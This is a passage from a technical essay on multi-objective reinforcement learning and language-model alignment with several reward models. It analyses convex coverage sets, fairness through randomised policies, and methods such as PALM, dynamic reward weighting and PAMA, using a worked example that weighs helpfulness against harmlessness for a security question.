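A and B are also optimal at equal weights, and each has a welfare of only 2. A finite convex coverage set can contain A and B and leave out the draw. So the fairest policy always belongs to the full convex hull of randomised policies, but an algorithm that returns one policy per weighting may not return it. Siddique and colleagues come close to making this point. They define the coverage set to include every tied policy, and they state in another proposition that randomised policies can be at least as fair as any deterministic one, which they illustrate by mixing policies from the set. The practical lesson is to compute the coverage set and then search mixtures of its policies for the highest welfare.

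Siddique and colleagues extend Envelope Q-learning in three steps. They replace the weighted sum with Gini welfare, add the rewards collected so far to the state, and then let the policy randomise. The second step is needed because the fair action can depend on what each group has already received. They test the new methods on three tasks. One is to manage sea otters and the abalone they eat, with each species' population as an objective. Another is to collect gold, gems and stones on a small grid, and the third is to choose advertisements for seven products. The new methods had the highest welfare scores in all three, but this is weak evidence because the other methods were not trained to maximise welfare.

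The hypervolumes are more informative, because neither kind of method trains on hypervolume directly:

| Method | Species (10⁴) | Resources (10⁵) | Advertising (10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope Q-learning | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini welfare | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Gini welfare with memory | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Gini welfare with memory and randomising | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Changing only the score lowered the hypervolume slightly. The gains came from memory and randomising, which fits the theory, although the differences in the advertising experiment are far smaller than the variation between runs. The experiments did not test the best lottery over the policies that Envelope Q-learning had already found. This comparison would take little compute and would show whether fairness needs special training or only a better choice from the existing set.

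### Language models with several reward models

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, reward models score it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When there are several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, developers commonly add up the scores with fixed weights.

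A single set of weights can hide disagreement among annotators. Zhong and colleagues show that if annotators weigh the qualities differently, training on their pooled judgements amounts to using their average weights. If half the annotators put 90% of the weight on helpfulness and half put 90% on harmlessness, the model is trained for equal weights, which none of them holds.

When users can have separate models, a convex coverage set is a natural target. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, an algorithm that builds a small approximate one. PALM lays out a grid of weightings, trains a model only where the existing ones might fall short, and removes redundant models. It guarantees a nearly optimal model for every weighting. The proven limit on the number of models is loose: for two rewards and no penalty, it allows about 560 models for an error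 of up to 20% of the best score plus 6% of the largest total reward. In the experiments, PALM's portfolios generally came closer to the optimum than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. Kim and colleagues also see a portfolio as a menu for people who can't choose weights. For example, someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model that weights of 75% and 25% produce.

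*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, and that this matters especially for language models. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) cites that paper and calls the limitation well known. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) make similar statements.

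Lu, Wang and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and others and the guide by Hayes and others. But the survey calls for a Pareto set only when policies must be deterministic, and a language model normally samples its responses at random. For a prompt $x$, the expected reward on objective $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x, y)$$

The expected reward vector is linear in the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$. If a model can produce any distribution over responses, the achievable reward vectors for one prompt are all the weighted averages of the individual responses' vectors, which form a convex set. Averaging over prompts keeps the set convex, so the front has no non-convex part and every point on it is optimal for some weighting of the rewards. Zhong and colleagues published essentially this proof in 2024, and the fronts they measured were convex.

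The proof also covers rewards with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but it wrongly treats the penalty as linear. The error is harmless here because the penalty for a mixture of two models is at most the average of their penalties, so the mixture does at least as well as the proof requires.

Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that the rewards are a complicated, non-convex function of the network's parameters. This is true, and it affects how hard the optimum is to find, but whether a weighting selects a policy depends on the set of achievable rewards.

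That set can still be non-convex if the network is too limited. Suppose a response has an opening and a body, each either helpful or cautious. Two helpful parts earn (1, 0), two cautious parts earn (0, 1), and a mismatch earns nothing. A network that chose the parts independently, each helpful with probability $p$, would earn $(p^2, (1-p)^2)$ on average, which is (0.25, 0.25) at $p = 0.5$. No weighting of the two rewards selects a $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Real language models choose later words based on earlier ones, so they avoid this failure.

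Gaps can also come from training that stops at a poor solution, or from ties like those along the edges of the two-state example. Dents return when a system has to pick one response from a short list, as *DARC* (2026) does when it trades a response's estimated value against people's disagreement about it. Only the supported choices are then guaranteed to be reproducible with a weighted sum.

### One prompt with three responses

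The most important exception arises when users judge each response separately. Suppose someone asks a security question. A full answer scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, a refusal scores (0, 1), and a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details scores (0.4, 0.4). The reference model gives each of these responses with equal probability.

Training maximises the weighted reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference. The optimum is

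$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With equal weights, the full answer and the refusal each score 0.5 and the partial answer scores 0.4. For $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities are proportional to $e^5$, $e^5$ and $e^4$, or about 148, 148 and 55. The table compares this model with three others:

| Training goal | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Expected reward on each objective | Average of the smaller reward |
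|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| Equal weights, β = 0.1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.484 | 0.062 |
| Equal weights, β close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Smaller reward of each response, β = 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0.404 | 0.386 |

Training on equal weights improves both expected rewards, as intended, but makes the partial answer less likely. Equal weights still give the partial answer its highest possible share at this penalty, 16%, because with unequal weights the rise in one extreme's score more than offsets the fall in the other's. With the uniform reference model, the penalty works like CAPQL's bonus for randomising, so the two extremes share the probability evenly.

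If only average rewards matter, leaving out the partial answer loses nothing, because a coin toss between full answers and refusals scores higher on both objectives. But the person asking gets only one response. If they need that response to be both useful and safe, the design in the last row is the right one, and it needs only an ordinary single reward equal to the smaller of the two scores.

A small difference in a formula can determine which of these designs results. Zhong and colleagues define a Tchebycheff score on a model's average rewards, but their version for reward models scores each response before averaging. With an ideal point of (1, 1), equal weights and no penalty, the coin toss scores higher when the formula is applied to average rewards (−0.25 versus −0.3), while the partial answer scores higher when it is applied to each response (−0.3 versus −0.5).

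Bao and colleagues describe the same pattern in a request for vulnerability-analysis code, where training on one score produces either unsafe help or needless refusal. Their stronger argument, which applies whatever the front's shape, is that a weighted sum lets enough helpfulness make up for any violation of safety. They therefore recommend hard limits or strict priorities for some objectives. Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) develops a related method that maximises one objective while keeping the others above thresholds. Here too, the designer must decide whether a threshold applies to the average or to each response. Requiring an average harmlessness of 0.4 allows full answers 60% of the time and refusals otherwise. Requiring 0.4 from every response rules out the full answer and leaves the partial answer as the most helpful choice.

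### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to replace fixed weights. One keeps the user's weights but multiplies the weighted reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

where $\Delta HV$ is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model added to the front found so far. The multiplier is 0.5 if the model added nothing and approaches 2 if it added a lot. It never changes the ratio between the objectives, so it can't make a weighted sum prefer an unsupported policy. It can only change how strongly the model learns at each step. GRPO, one of the three training algorithms they use, normally divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, which would cancel the multiplier.

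The other method needs no preferences from the user. It adjusts each weight according to how well that objective's gradient, the direction of fastest improvement, agrees with the sum of all the gradients:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\, \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k\right), \quad \text{then rescale the weights to sum to 1}$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ set how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight if improving it also helps the others, or if its own gradient is still steep. When the objectives are qualities of a mathematical solution, this focuses training on the qualities the model can still learn to improve. If the objectives represented groups of people, the same rule would favour whichever group was easiest to help.

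The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. A simple rule measured clarity by looking for explicit steps such as "first" and "second". The multiplier gave better results than fixed weights on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons. The gradient method did better, and reached its front in about six fewer training steps on average.

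The table shows accuracy, response length in tokens (word pieces) and clarity, averaged over each front. Both fixed-weight columns use the same weights, 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the others, but come from the two separate experiments:

| Algorithm | Fixed weights, multiplier experiment | Fixed weights, gradient experiment | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.7%, 650, 0.970 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
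| REINFORCE | 77.8%, 676, 0.985 | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 83.0%, 565, 0.967 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

Given suitable training, fixed weights could reach the part of the front that the gradient method reached. The gradient method beats the fixed weights from its own experiment on all three objectives under GRPO and REINFORCE. But the multiplier experiment used different settings, including the learning-rate schedule, and its fixed weights did about as well as the gradient method. With GRPO, the two results are almost identical.

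There is also a more general reason to doubt that the front's shape explains the gains. The true optimum of a weighted sum with positive weights is never dominated. If a new method beats fixed weights on every objective under the same rewards and penalties, the fixed-weight training must have failed to reach its optimum. An unsupported policy would be better than that optimum on some objectives and worse on others.

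Lu, Wang and colleagues report that their methods helped little with two other models, for which shorter responses reduced accuracy. This case matters most for stakeholders, because their interests also conflict.

### PAMA

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, choose the weights differently. An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, finds the weights that minimize the length of the combined gradient. If that length is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary; otherwise, following the combined gradient improves every objective at once. For a model with billions of parameters, comparing whole gradients takes too much computation.

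The PAMA method compares one number per objective, the response's advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero, then chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. Since no advantage is now negative, the combined advantage equals the smallest individual one. A response is therefore reinforced only if it scores better than expected on every objective.

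The veto can block improvements that everyone would want. In the example with three responses, the reference model earns 0.467 on each objective. The full answer and the refusal each score lower on one objective, and the partial answer scores lower on both. If PAMA applies its rule to each response separately, as the formula suggests, it changes nothing, even though choosing between the full answer and the refusal with equal probability would raise both averages to 0.5. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses, which this example depends on.

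They compared PAMA with fixed weights and with MGDA-UB, a cheaper version of the gradient method. These are the average rewards on test data:

| Model | Reward | MGDA-UB | Fixed weights | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters) | Positive sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| | Length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters) | Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
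| | Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA beat the fixed-weight model on both objectives, so the fixed-weight model had probably not reached its own optimum. On LLaMA-2, PAMA was the most harmless but wrote the shortest responses, about 440 characters against 1,270 for MGDA-UB, although the goal was long responses. He and Maghsudi say PAMA optimises both objectives effectively, but none of the three LLaMA-2 models dominates another. Choosing at random between PAMA and MGDA-UB, with suitable probabilities, would beat the fixed-weight model on both rewards on average. That should not be possible if a policy has been trained to maximise a weighted sum, so this again looks like a training problem. The LLaMA-2 results come from a single run.

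Lu, Wang and colleagues also tested PAMA on their mathematics problems, using their own implementation because the original code was not public. Its accuracy was about 36%, compared with 76% to 84% for fixed weights, and its responses nearly reached the length limit. The veto might explain this, since few responses beat expectations on three objectives at once, but another possible explanation is that their implementation differs from the original.

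Neither approach returns a set of policies for stakeholders to choose from. Jiang and colleagues note that methods based on multiple-gradient descent typically produce one Pareto-stationary solution per run and do not tailor it to a stated preference.

### Questions that decide which set to compute

A designer can settle most of the choice before training anything:

| Question | If the answer is yes, compute |
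|---|---|
| Have the groups agreed on a welfare function and on comparable scales? | The one policy that maximises it |
| Can each user have a separate policy, and does a weighted sum describe each user's preferences? | A convex coverage set, or a small approximation |
| Must everyone share one policy, with a fixed exchange rate that nobody knows yet? | A convex coverage set |
| Do the groups care about averages, and would they accept lotteries or taking turns? | A convex coverage set, then the fairest mixture of its policies |
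| Must the policy be deterministic, with no agreed exchange rate? | The Pareto set of the deterministic policies allowed |
| Do we know only how each group ranks the policies? | The Pareto set of the policies it has ranked |
| Does each outcome count separately? | A policy trained on the utility of single outcomes or, if the utility is unknown, a set based on whole distributions |

The district will build only one clinic, and the towns have not agreed on how to weigh their interests against each other, so the council should see the crossroads as an option. In the security question, each person reads only one response, so the developer should decide what makes a single response acceptable and reward that directly.
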